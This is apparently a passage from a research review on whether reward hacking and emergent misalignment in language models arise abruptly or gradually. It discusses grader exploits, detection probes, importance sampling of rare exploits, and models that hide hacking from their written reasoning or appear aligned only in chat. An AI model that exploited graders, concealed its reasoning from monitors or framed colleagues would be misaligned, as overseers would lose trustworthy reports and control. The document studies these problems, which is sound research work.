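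The model moved gradually from mistaking hacks for solutions to submitting them despite recognizing that they fail, even though this looks like a change in kind. The acknowledgment rate was 34% at step 80 and 52% at step 140, and its log-odds rose faster between steps 40 and 80 than at any later reported stage.

Beigi and colleagues also looked for signs of these assessments in the model's internal activity before it answered. For each kind of answer, they took the difference between the average activity for high-scoring and low-scoring answers as a direction. These directions became detectable near steps 22, 43 and 96, a few steps before the answers passed their cutoffs. Removing all three directions from the model's activity lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and hardly affected its coding accuracy when no evaluator was involved. This partly meets Zhao's requirement that researchers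 disable a mechanism to show that it matters. However, narrow-honest programs also became less common and ordinary failures became more common, which suggests that the directions affect more than cheating.

The hack rates at three model sizes can be explained without a threshold, although the researchers describe the effect of size as threshold-like. By the end of training, the hack rate was 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for one with 14 billion. In log-odds, the rate rose by about 1.1 per doubling of size between the two smaller models and by 0.7 with the doubling from 7 to 14 billion.

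### Knowing how to hack without hacking

The probe score can stay high even when hacking almost disappears. At step 180, Beigi and colleagues made copies of the model and continued training them with different rewards. With the true reward, the hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the probe score stayed near 0.73. When the researchers restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, the hack rate rose from 3% to 25% in 22 steps.

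They compare those 22 steps with the 164 it took at the start of training and call the return 7.5 times as fast. This probably overstates the difference, because the second rise began at 3% and the original model may have started far lower. A fairer comparison would use the number of steps the original run took to go from 3% to 25%. Still, the experiment shows that hacking can rise quickly without the model having to learn anything new about the loopholes. Someone who saw only the hack rate could wrongly conclude that the model had just discovered them.

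Blocking two of the three loopholes gave a similar result. The model switched to the one that still earned reward, and within 60 steps 49% to 61% of programs used it, depending on which loophole was left. The model's explanations of that exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before its use increased. Under random rewards, the probe score fell back toward 0.15 and hacking nearly stopped.

Similar precursors can grow without widespread hacking. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its o3 model reasoned increasingly about grading, rewards and oversight during a stretch of reinforcement learning before any safety training, while the rate of observed successful reward hacking in its training environments remained very low. A monitor that treated such reasoning as a sign of imminent hacking would have raised a false alarm, at least during that stretch.

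Researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research later tested whether beliefs about the grader affected o3's behavior (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They fine-tuned copies of several o3 checkpoints on invented documents about what the grader and other authorities prefer. In one pair of copies, the first copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

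Of two copies of an early checkpoint, the one taught that the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other. For a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%. The difference in log-odds grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints on neutral choices of coding style and found that the grader's influence tended to grow. That fits a gradual change, but four checkpoints can't rule out a jump between two of them.

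### Estimating exploits too rare to sample

In an April 2026 study, EleutherAI tried to estimate the probability of hacking directly while it was still very low. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on examples of programs that exploited flawed graders. They then gave it coding problems with other kinds of exploit, each with a hint about its grader's flaw. They generated 64 answers per problem to find the true exploit rates at early checkpoints.

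The researchers compared these rates with estimates from importance sampling, a way of studying rare events by making them more common and then correcting for the increase. Suppose a model begins its reasoning with "the checker can be bypassed" once in 100,000 attempts, and then exploits the grader in 20% of those cases. Exploits by this route occur twice in a million attempts, too rarely to find by ordinary testing. A second model, the donor, writes the same opening 10% of the time. The researchers take openings from the donor, let the first model continue, and count how often it exploits the grader. They then multiply each success by the opening's probability under the first model divided by its probability under the donor, here 0.00001/0.1, or 0.0001. The average over all attempts is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.0001, or two in a million, which is the correct rate.

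The method fails in practice if the donor rarely writes the openings that precede exploits. Suppose the first model also exploits the grader once in 10,000 attempts after an ordinary opening that the donor almost never produces. A test of realistic size would miss nearly all of these exploits, and the estimate would be about 50 times too low.

EleutherAI's early errors were much larger. At the first checkpoint, the estimated rate was 3 in a billion and the measured rate was 290,000 in a billion, about 100,000 times higher. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell by a factor of a thousand while the measured rate rose by half. The estimates became more accurate once exploits were common enough to count directly, but by then they were less useful. Later estimates were too high, and some exceeded 100%, which is possible because the correction weights have no upper limit.

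The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI fitted a line to the first few estimates for each type of exploit and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would pass 10%. With data up to about checkpoint 14, the six cases that later passed 10% all had steeper slopes than the ten that didn't. But eight of those ten came from models trained on unrelated or differently chosen data. The other two were exploits that stayed rare in the model trained to exploit graders, and they would rank below all six about 4% of the time even if slopes were unrelated to the outcome.

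### The same rise in log-odds

The measured rates rose from 0.00029 to 0.61. Converting these rates to log-odds shows how much of the change happened while exploits were still rare.

| Checkpoint | Exploit rate | Log-odds | Rise since previous checkpoint (percentage points) | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | −8.1 | – | – |
| 6 | 0.30% | −5.8 | 0.27 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 0.45% | −5.4 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
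| 25 | 1.1% | −4.5 | 0.65 | 0.9 |
| 44 | 6.6% | −2.7 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 76 | 35% | −0.6 | 28 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 44% | −0.2 | 9 | 0.4 |
| 228 | 61% | 0.4 | 17 | 0.7 |

The hacking rate rose most in percentage points between checkpoints 44 and 76, but its log-odds rose most between the first two measurements, when the rate increased by only about a quarter of a percentage point. By checkpoint 25, the log-odds had made over 40% of their total rise, though the rate was still only 1.1%.

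The first value is very uncertain, however, because it comes from only two exploits in roughly 10,000 attempts. With a third exploit, the later change would have been the larger one in log-odds too. It is safer to conclude that the rise from 6.6% to 35% doesn't stand out in log-odds. From checkpoint 15 to checkpoint 76, the log-odds rose by 0.06 to 0.10 per step, with no sudden increase where the percentage curve looks steepest.

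Averaging over types of exploit may hide a more abrupt rise in some of them. Four of the more complicated types did not appear until checkpoint 25, when their combined rate was about 0.1%. At checkpoint 44 it was 4%, a rise of 3.7 in log-odds over 19 steps, which is twice the rise for all types together. However, researchers picked out these four because they started late, which makes a steep early rise more likely, and the 0.1% probably represents only about four exploits.

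The checkpoint numbers are not entirely reliable either. EleutherAI's description of the training lists checkpoints at steps 1, 5, 14, 27, 53, 74, 145 and 282, but its results use different numbers, which are the ones in the table. The description also states in one place that training used the problems set aside for testing, and the stated number of passes through the data fits that set better than the intended training set. If the model was trained on the test problems, it learned the tested exploits directly instead of generalizing from others.

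The bigger limitation is that the model was trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate exploits the researchers supplied, so it never had to find an exploit before learning from it. For a behavior with probability p, this training reduces −ln p, which raises the log-odds at a rate proportional to 1 − p. In a simple mathematical model, the log-odds therefore rise steadily from the start, because 1 − p is close to 1 while the behavior is rare. Under the plain policy gradient described earlier, the rate is almost zero for a rare hack. The steady climb in EleutherAI's data may therefore come from the training method and might not appear in reinforcement learning.

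### Accidental and deliberate exploits

EleutherAI's importance sampling failed early on because the donor's openings contained explicit reasoning about cheating, while most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce exploitative code. The researchers searched the reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass" and found none in 35 of 56 exploits at checkpoint 15, compared with 32 of 192 at checkpoint 44. The first such word also tended to appear earlier at checkpoint 44, 41% of the way through the reasoning instead of 74%.

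Combining these shares with the exploit rates shows how each kind grew.

| Kind of exploit | Rate at checkpoint 15 | Rate at checkpoint 44 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exploit-related words | 0.28% | 1.1% | About 4 times |
| Exploit-related words | 0.17% | 5.5% | About 33 times |

Both kinds became more common, but apparently deliberate exploits grew much faster. Such words already appeared in one of the four exploits at checkpoint 6 and 21 of the 56 at checkpoint 15, so these exploits weren't new at checkpoint 44. The typical exploit changed from accidental to deliberate because one rare behavior outgrew another, which required no sudden discovery.

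A word search is only a rough guide to intent. A model can exploit a flaw deliberately without using any of the listed words, and it can use "bypass" while discussing something harmless. Part of the apparent shift could also come from a change in how openly the model describes its plan. Beigi and colleagues found that about a third of the exploit explanations their model gave when questioned were missing from its ordinary reasoning.

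Hacking doesn't always show in a model's written reasoning, and this can affect onset dates. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied models given math problems with the answer disguised as a problem ID. The models' written reasoning often looked legitimate. To find the true hacks, the researchers replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model's answer became wrong too.

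Wang and colleagues' detector computes how the model's parameters would have to change to make a given response more likely, then groups responses whose changes are similar. An expert (in the experiments, another language model) looks at 16 examples from each group to decide which group contains hacks. On the math problems, the detector worked from the earliest checkpoints, before hacking became dominant near step 20. Methods based on reading the reasoning or cutting it short did much worse until the hacking was obvious in the text. A team relying on those methods could record a sudden onset when the hacking had only become more visible. Wang and colleagues describe hacking as emerging gradually before it dominates.

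### The direction of parameter updates

Researchers can compare the direction in which training has changed a model's parameters at different times. In the preliminary study *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (May 2026), Deng, Huang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems with a similar loophole. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the starting values from those at steps 20 and 80. They then found the main direction of each change using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate patterns ranked by size.

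One measurement compares the directions at steps 20 and 80, with a similarity of 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. In a run without hacking, the average similarity was about 0.8 for nearly all types of matrix. In a run with hacking, the average was about 0.2 lower, and similarity in the least similar layers sometimes fell below 0.1.

If training first moves the parameters 1 unit east and then turns north, the total movement has a similarity of 0.8 to the original direction after 0.75 units north, and 0.6 after 1.33 units. In this example, the hacking run, at 0.6, would have moved almost twice as far north as the clean run, at 0.8.

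Deng and colleagues call these changes sharp rotations, but two checkpoints aren't enough to tell whether the direction turned suddenly. In their unmodified run, proxy reward leveled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps, so one checkpoint probably came before hacking took over and the other after. The direction could have turned steadily over 60 steps or all at once, and before hacking rose or after it. Measuring the angle every few steps would distinguish these cases and show whether the rotation gives any advance warning of hacking.

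A second experiment gives better evidence that the direction matters. The researchers briefly trained the model on clean examples, recorded the main directions of change, and then restricted reinforcement learning to those directions. After two passes through the data, true reward was between 0.51 and 0.53 with the restriction and zero without it. So learning to hack seems to need changes that learning to solve the problems doesn't. But an unrestricted run could begin those changes in the first few steps and build them up slowly.

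A model may not need to learn a new concept to start taking shortcuts. Wu and Tang found that the internal direction they associated with taking shortcuts was almost identical before and after training that produced hacking, with a similarity of at least 0.99. In their models, training seems to have changed how often an existing concept affected behavior more than it changed the concept itself.

### Gradual growth or a change in kind?

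The strongest evidence for continuity would be a measurement, made before training, that predicts which hack will take over and when. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, made one for models trained on math problems with a language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept meaningless answers, like a single opening brace. For each of 14 patterns, the researchers multiplied the rate at which the model produced it before training by the rate at which the judge accepted it. They call the expected number of rewarded responses with that pattern per training step its exposure.

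In all 12 main runs where a pattern took off, the pattern with the highest exposure took off first. The number of steps before takeoff was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so a pattern with ten times the exposure took off in about a tenth as many steps. The simple growth model described earlier predicts this relationship when groups of responses are small, as they were in these runs. The hacks appear to have been spreading from the beginning, at a speed the researchers could calculate.

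This regularity holds for one training recipe, and under a different recipe the starting hack rate may not predict the onset date. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns by fine-tuning, because the original policy produced any of them only 19 times in almost 175,000 responses. Without planting, no pattern took off within 300 steps. Exposure also did not predict later takeovers. In three of four runs with one kind of planted pair, the pattern that took off second had replaced the first by the end, because the judge accepted it more often.

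The case for a change in kind is that a model that understands why a grader fails can do things an accidental exploiter can't. An accidental exploit depends on a particular piece of bad code, and fixing the flaw may end it. Beigi and colleagues' models switched to whichever loophole still earned reward, and their explanations of a loophole improved before they used it more. If deliberate exploitation also carries over to new graders, a slow increase during one run could produce a high hack rate as soon as the model encounters a different loophole.

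So far, the evidence supports a real difference between accidental and deliberate hacking in individual responses, but not a sudden change in the policy that produces them. Accidental and deliberate exploits coexisted in EleutherAI's model, and mistaken and knowing acceptance of hacks coexisted in Beigi and colleagues' model. In both, the balance shifted over many steps. To show that deliberate hacking was new, researchers would have to sample the starting model heavily enough to find it if it were there. They would also have to search for reasoning about the grader's flaws, since a count of successful hacks would include accidental ones.

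## Sudden broad misalignment and the study that disputes it

A model that learns to behave badly on one kind of task sometimes starts to behave badly on others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. It can follow training on examples of bad behavior on a narrow task, or training that rewards hacking. It differs from reward hacking because training doesn't reward the wider misbehavior. It matters to the dispute over sharp transitions because other researchers have directly re-examined a reported transition of this kind, which no one appears to have done for the 2022 simulations.

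*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known case. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began recommending crimes in answers to questions unrelated to code. When the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect mostly disappeared. The measured rate of misaligned answers also depended on the questions, at 20% on eight that the researchers selected and 6% on 48 that they had fixed in advance.

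### Misalignment that rises with hacking

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that learning to hack could have the same effect. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to develop Claude. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, scores on all their misalignment tests rose sharply when the model learned to hack. This is better evidence that the rise coincided with learning to hack than that it was sudden, since a model can learn to hack over one training step or over fifty.

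In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models. They trained four models of 7 billion to 120 billion parameters on programming problems with three known loopholes. In one setting, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In the other, they first fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 invented documents that described the loopholes. All four models learned to hack in the first setting, for most strengths of the KL penalty, but only two did in the second.

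Misalignment followed much less consistently. In the second setting, most of the increase in misalignment came from one of six tests, in which an AI trading assistant can frame a human colleague to expand its own role.

| Run | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
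| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

A sudden rise in the six-test average could therefore come from a single scenario. The judge could also create false jumps. With the original grading instructions, it sometimes marked gibberish or confusion as misaligned, so if training briefly disrupted a model's writing, its values could have appeared to change. Golechha and colleagues fixed this with a stricter judge. But they tested every checkpoint in only one run, and in the others they picked a checkpoint just after hacking peaked. Their results are informative about whether misalignment follows hacking, but much less informative about how abruptly it appears.

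Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer link in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by cheating. Misalignment rose along with hacking, but not in runs that never learned to hack. Each run lasted only 24 steps, so a change spread over five steps would take up a fifth of the plot.

Part of this timing follows from how GRPO works. The model gets no training signal from a group in which every response hacks, and little signal about hacking before the first hacks appear, so most updates that reinforce hacking happen while the hack rate is rising. If each of these updates also pushed the model slightly toward misbehavior elsewhere, misalignment would rise over the same steps and then level off, so a steep misalignment curve may simply reflect the shape of the hack-rate curve. Jose and Stastny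 did see misalignment level off in models that they had first trained on documents describing hacking as acceptable.

But learning to hack doesn't always make a model broadly misaligned. When the training prompt described hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack, but its misalignment scores were close to those of models that never had, so the tests were measuring something other than hacking.

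Beigi and colleagues found similar timing in their coding model. On Betley and colleagues' questions, misalignment began to rise about 45 steps after the probe score did. That puts the rise near step 169, within a few steps of the start of sustained hacking.

The misbehavior can look broad or narrow depending on where researchers test for it. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that, after further training from human feedback, MacDiarmid and colleagues' model appeared aligned in chat but still misbehaved in programming tasks. A later Anthropic study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* by Qi, Wright and colleagues, describes a model that took seriously harmful actions to satisfy a grader but appeared aligned when there was no clear grader.

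### A turn inside a small adapter

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for a transition inside the model. They fine-tuned it on bad examples, without reinforcement learning, keeping the original model fixed and training only a small set of extra parameters called an adapter. The simplest kind, a rank-1 adapter, adds α(a·x)b to a layer's output, where x is the layer's input, a and b are learned vectors, and α is a fixed scale. The vector a determines how strongly the adapter responds to an input, and b determines the direction in which it shifts the output.

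*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a speculative theory paper that draws on this work, reports that the adapters learned a direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. The change appeared in both the adapters' parameters and the models' behavior, across several model families and sizes.

To detect a turn, Turner and colleagues compared the adapter's movement before and after each step. If v(t) is one of the adapter's vectors at step t, the measure is the cosine of the angle between v(t−5) − v(t) and v(t+5) − v(t). It is −1 when the vector continues in a straight line, 0 when it turns at a right angle, and 1 when it reverses direction.

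This measure can rise without a turn. Suppose each five-step movement combines steady progress of length d with random noise of length n, where the noise is at right angles to the progress and independent between movements. The cosine is then about −d²/(d² + n²). If d is three times n, this is −0.9. If progress slows until d is a third of n, it is −0.1, close to the 0 that a right-angle turn would give, even though the steady progress never changed direction. Researchers therefore need to check that the adapter was still making progress when the measure spiked.

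The match with behavior has a similar complication. The theory paper mentions a change in how misalignment scales, which probably means that Turner and colleagues amplified the adapter and measured how much more the model misbehaved. Amplification can reveal a tendency too weak to show in ordinary answers, but it can also make gradual growth look like a jump. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer are −8 without the adapter, and the adapter adds 2, 3 and 4 at three successive checkpoints.

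| Checkpoint | Misaligned answers, normal adapter | Misaligned answers, adapter tripled |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2% | 12% |
| Second | 0.7% | 73% |
| Third | 1.8% | 98% |

The adapter strengthens by the same amount each time, but only the tripled version looks like a phase transition.

### How much of the change concerns alignment

In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, Arnold and Lörch (2025) began with the whole distribution of a model's answers instead of a judge's verdicts. They measured how fast this distribution changed during fine-tuning and how much of the change they could explain with traits described in plain English, such as alignment.

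To illustrate such a share with an invented example, suppose the distance between two checkpoints is the fraction of probability that must move between answers to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose also that fine-tuning moves 60% of the probability, mostly because answers become shorter and more confident, while misaligned answers rise from 0% to 2%. Alignment then accounts for 2 of the 60 points, or about 3%. Grouping answers by a trait can never increase the distance, because answers that differ only in other ways end up in the same group.

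Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Arnold and Lörch attributed about 3% of the change to alignment. If that figure is right, even a sharp change in the whole distribution would be weak evidence of a sharp change in alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein also report that alignment declined last, after changes in style and persona had peaked, whereas the theory paper describes the traits as changing together.

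Arnold and Lörch also found that behavior changed substantially later than the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data push on the model's parameters. The theory paper treats this peak as an early warning. It may be a useful one, but measuring behavior as a percentage could be enough to produce the delay. Suppose updates raise the log-odds of a misaligned answer from −7 to 1 between steps 50 and 150, and the updates grow steadily until step 100, then shrink at the same rate. At step 100, when the updates are largest, the log-odds are halfway, at −3, but only 5% of answers are misaligned. The percentage rises fastest near step 118 and reaches 50% at step 125. A gap between the peak in the gradient norm and the fastest change in behavior therefore doesn't imply two separate changes in the model.

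### What *An Emergent Mirage* tested

*An Emergent Mirage* directly challenges these findings. The study fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. It trained the model on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again, and also in the opposite order. It used both a rank-1 adapter and a larger adapter that modified more of the network.

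The misalignment appeared again, which supports the basic effect. At first, however, removing it took only about 40 safe examples, and the model then stayed aligned even when the researchers went back to the risky answers. This seemed to agree with *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026), which had restored alignment with a few hundred harmless examples.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the near-instant recovery disappeared, and a model that had recovered could become misaligned again. The study doesn't establish why length mattered. Longer answers contain more tokens, so 40 long examples may provide much more training than 40 short ones. Longer answers may also look safer to a judge.

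Short tests can overstate recovery in another way. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that some interventions remove misalignment on existing evaluations but leave it in place when the prompt contains certain cues.

The study's evidence against Turner and colleagues' internal signature is weaker. The researchers saw the rank-1 adapter's direction change abruptly near step 200 in the first round of risky training, but the change didn't recur in later rounds or match the misalignment scores. However, those scores came from a larger adapter trained in a separate run, so the two wouldn't have to match even if Turner and colleagues were right.

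The gradient norm in the larger adapter's run also spiked near step 200, and the researchers call this spike spurious. They may be right, for example if both runs reached an unusual batch of questions at that step, but the spike could also be the transition they were looking for. It didn't recur in later rounds, but that is weak evidence against a transition, because an adapter that has already learned a direction may not have to learn it again. The researchers also tested behavior only at every 25th checkpoint, too rarely to show whether misalignment rose over 5 steps or 20.

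Despite its title, the study doesn't test whether a continuous metric would remove the jump, as Schaeffer and colleagues did for emergent abilities. The judge scored each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They report only the share of misaligned answers, though they could also have plotted the average alignment score.

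Their results therefore weaken claims about how quickly alignment returns, and give some reason to doubt that a turn in the adapter reliably marks the start of misalignment. They don't affect Arnold and Lörch's measurements of the whole output distribution. They also don't bear directly on MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments or on sudden rises in hack rates, because the study involved no reinforcement learning or proxy reward.

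### Scores without a cutoff

Schreiber and Goldstein come closer to the missing test. They fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, had a judge score 720 completions per model from 0 to 10, and compared the averages without applying a cutoff to individual answers. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, the gap in average score between the insecure and secure versions stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then grew sharply.

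It wasn't typical, however. Only 2 of the 12 models became misaligned with both random seeds. For one of these, Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Schreiber and Goldstein say misalignment emerges late, meaning late relative to learning the task. At step 8, the DeepSeek model was a fifth of the way through training but had already learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, and much earlier relative to task learning, probably because the advice resembles the behavior the test measures.

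Schreiber and Goldstein call a checkpoint safe if the gap isn't statistically significant, so the onset also depends on how many answers they test. Suppose the gap grows by 0.1 points per step and individual scores have a standard deviation of 3. The gap becomes significant after about 3 steps with 720 independent answers per model, and after about 10 steps with 72.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that average misalignment mostly rose logarithmically as training loss fell, with some fluctuations. Misalignment could still change suddenly over time, because the loss sometimes fell quickly and then leveled off.

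Cutoffs seem to matter less when researchers only compare a model before and after training. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), moving the cutoff between 20 and 40 left the direction of change the same in over 96% of 75 runs. But moving the cutoff can still shift the onset or make the rise steeper, even when the direction stays the same. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) add in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that models with nearly the same overall rate can misbehave in very different ways. An overall rate that stays flat could therefore hide a switch from one kind of misbehavior to another.

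Low rates of misalignment can also be hard to interpret. *Position* (2026) reports that 5.9% of coherent answers counted as misaligned after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, which is close to the rates some researchers have found after training on malicious data. A rise from zero to 5% may therefore have little to do with harmful content in the training data.

Nadaf (2026) ran into the same problem in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. A Qwen model the same size as the one in *An Emergent Mirage* gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after 375 steps of training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after 375 steps on the educational version. The judge's alignment scores also took only about ten values, so the rate mostly reflected how often the judge gave one particular score.

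Nadaf therefore used a continuous measure, the average log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers minus that of aligned answers of similar length. The first training update predicted how much this margin would later change on different prompts, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. The predicted pattern was fully present by step 20 and hardly changed through step 375. This suggests the model's preferences start to shift well before a judge sees much misbehavior. But the margin also rose in the educational version, which means much of the shift wasn't specific to bad examples.

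Nadaf also tested whether fine-tuning gives the model something new. Before fine-tuning, Nadaf compared the model's internal activity on prompts that described the speaker as reckless with its activity on prompts that described the speaker as cautious. The difference followed similar directions in four unrelated subjects. Removing random directions throughout fine-tuning had no effect on misaligned answers, while removing these directions cut them from 27.7% to zero. Adding these directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

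This is close to the test Zhao proposed for a new mechanism, although removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior. But the directions existed before fine-tuning. At least in this model, broad misalignment seems to come from training that strengthens an existing tendency, and that strengthening could happen quickly or slowly.

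## How the cases compare and which tests separate the two accounts

Most of the studies so far recorded a steep change without showing whether the policy switched abruptly or moved gradually through intermediate stages. Seven tests could help decide between these accounts. Researchers have run some of them on reward hacking and others only on related kinds of training.

### Finer sampling

Measuring a policy more often shrinks the largest change between neighboring measurements if the policy changes gradually, but not if it jumps. The table compares a hack rate whose log-odds rise by 0.1 per step, about the speed of one of the faster CHERRL runs, with one that jumps from 1% to 99% in one step.

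| Steps between checkpoints | Largest change, smooth curve (percentage points) | Largest change, jump (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 98 |
| 50 | 85 | 98 |
| 20 | 46 | 98 |
| 10 | 24 | 98 |
| 5 | 12 | 98 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 98 |

No spacing between measurements is fine enough to prove a jump, because a steep enough smooth curve would look the same. A smooth curve ten times as steep, for example, would still change by 99 points between checkpoints 10 steps apart. Within a training run, the finest possible spacing is one update. Across network sizes, the limit is coarser because a layer can't grow by less than one unit. Noise also limits what close spacing can show. With 256 attempts per checkpoint, the difference between two readings near 50% has a standard error of 4.4 points, which is more than the original, less steep curve changes in one step.

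In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) sampled more finely around an apparent transition. The study trained Mistral-7B with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It tried 13 values of β, a setting that scales the preference term, with extra values where a coarser sweep had looked unstable. It then measured how strongly each model favored the right answers to three logic problems.

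This score was positive at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 but slightly negative at 0.009 and 0.015. Pollanen describes a narrow pocket with sharp edges. However, the six scores from β = 0.008 to 0.020 have a standard deviation of only 0.10, less than the standard deviation of about 0.13 across five seeds at β = 0.006. Seeds may vary less at other settings, but the score at β = 0.010 was +0.04 in the main sweep and averaged +0.29 over five runs. The data fit a broad, noisy hump, and the sharp edges come largely from sorting scores near zero into positive and negative.

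### Continuous scores and direct descriptions of behavior

If scoring created a jump, a continuous measure of the same behavior should change gradually. For a car that blocks a ramp, such a measure could be the fraction of time it is stopped. If the policy really switched, this fraction should change abruptly too.

Continuous measures can still mislead, as apparently synchronized jumps in a small language model illustrate. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They ran five seeds and sorted the generated words into correct ones, which appear in Shakespeare's text, and incorrect ones. Several measures shifted around epochs 230 to 250, although the training loss fell smoothly. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters,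 and the number of different incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply.

Hong and Hong's main measure divides the text into blocks of 21 words, counts the correct words in each block, and divides the variance of the counts by their mean. A Poisson distribution, the standard model of independent random events, has a ratio of 1, and a lower ratio means more regular counts. The ratio for correct words went from about 1 to well below 1, while the ratio for incorrect words did the opposite. Hong and Hong take this flip as evidence of an internal reorganization, partly because it coincided with changes in other measures.

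A rise in the share of words the model gets right can produce the flip by itself. Suppose each word in a block of 21 is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The number of correct words then has a mean of 21p and a variance of 21p(1 − p), so the ratio of variance to mean is 1 − p. For incorrect words, the ratio is p. As p rises from 5% to 95%, however slowly, the ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.05 for correct words and rises from 0.05 to 0.95 for incorrect ones. The study also measures the distance from a Poisson distribution, which changes with p too. These measures therefore add little independent evidence to a plot of p.

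Two effects described earlier could also have sharpened the rise in p. A word counts as correct only if every letter is right, and by default the model always wrote its most likely next character. The timing is also less exact than "synchronized" suggests, because the growth in correct vocabulary sped up over epochs 250 to 400. The arithmetic doesn't explain some results, such as the brief return of the correct-word ratio toward 1 during the transition. But agreement between several continuous measures is strong evidence only if the measures could have disagreed.

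Direct measurements raise doubt about whether the problematic policies on the merging highway simply switched from merging to stopping. Pan and colleagues' benchmark for the version that rewarded speed had 16 acceptable policies and 7 problematic ones. A problematic policy had a greater average distance from a trusted policy than an acceptable one did only 53% to 55% of the time, depending on the distance measure, compared with 50% by chance. A detector based on the range of distances within a rollout did better, at 71%. A simple switch to stopping should have made the average distance separate the two groups better. But with so few policies these percentages are imprecise, and the trusted policy, a network with one layer of four units, may have been a poor reference.

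### Many seeds

One test is to train many copies of a network at each size and compare their results. If each run either finds the hack or misses it, results near the transition should form two clusters, with few runs between them. If the policy changes gradually with size, the results should form one cluster that shifts as size increases.

Zhao and colleagues found two clusters in their language models and tested for them with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the results are from the best-fitting single-peaked distribution. To check whether ordinary training noise was responsible, they also plotted the distribution of training loss across 80 runs, which had a single smooth peak.

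The test needs many runs. If 10% of runs at some size end in hacking, five runs have a 41% chance of including at least one that does, while 20 runs have an 88% chance. High variance between seeds is not enough to show two clusters. Pollanen found that variance peaked near the supposed transition, but it would also peak wherever a single cluster moved steeply, because small differences between runs have their largest effect there.

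Two clusters of runs don't prove a sudden change within a run either. Suppose the log-odds of hacking rise by 0.1 per step in every run, but the runs reach 50% at different times, spread evenly over 400 steps. Each run takes 44 steps to go from 10% to 90%. Halfway through the 400 steps, only 11% of runs are between 10% and 90%, and the rest form two groups near 0% and 100%. In log-odds, the same runs are spread evenly from −20 to 20, with no clusters. Researchers should look for clusters on an unbounded scale such as log-odds, and train for long enough that late runs can finish changing.

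### Comparing a smooth curve with a break

Change-point methods estimate where a series of measurements changes level or slope. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applies two of them to checkpoints of a language model learning grammar, and interprets a detected change point as a qualitative transition. Detection alone doesn't justify that interpretation, because many such methods also find a break in a curve that has none.

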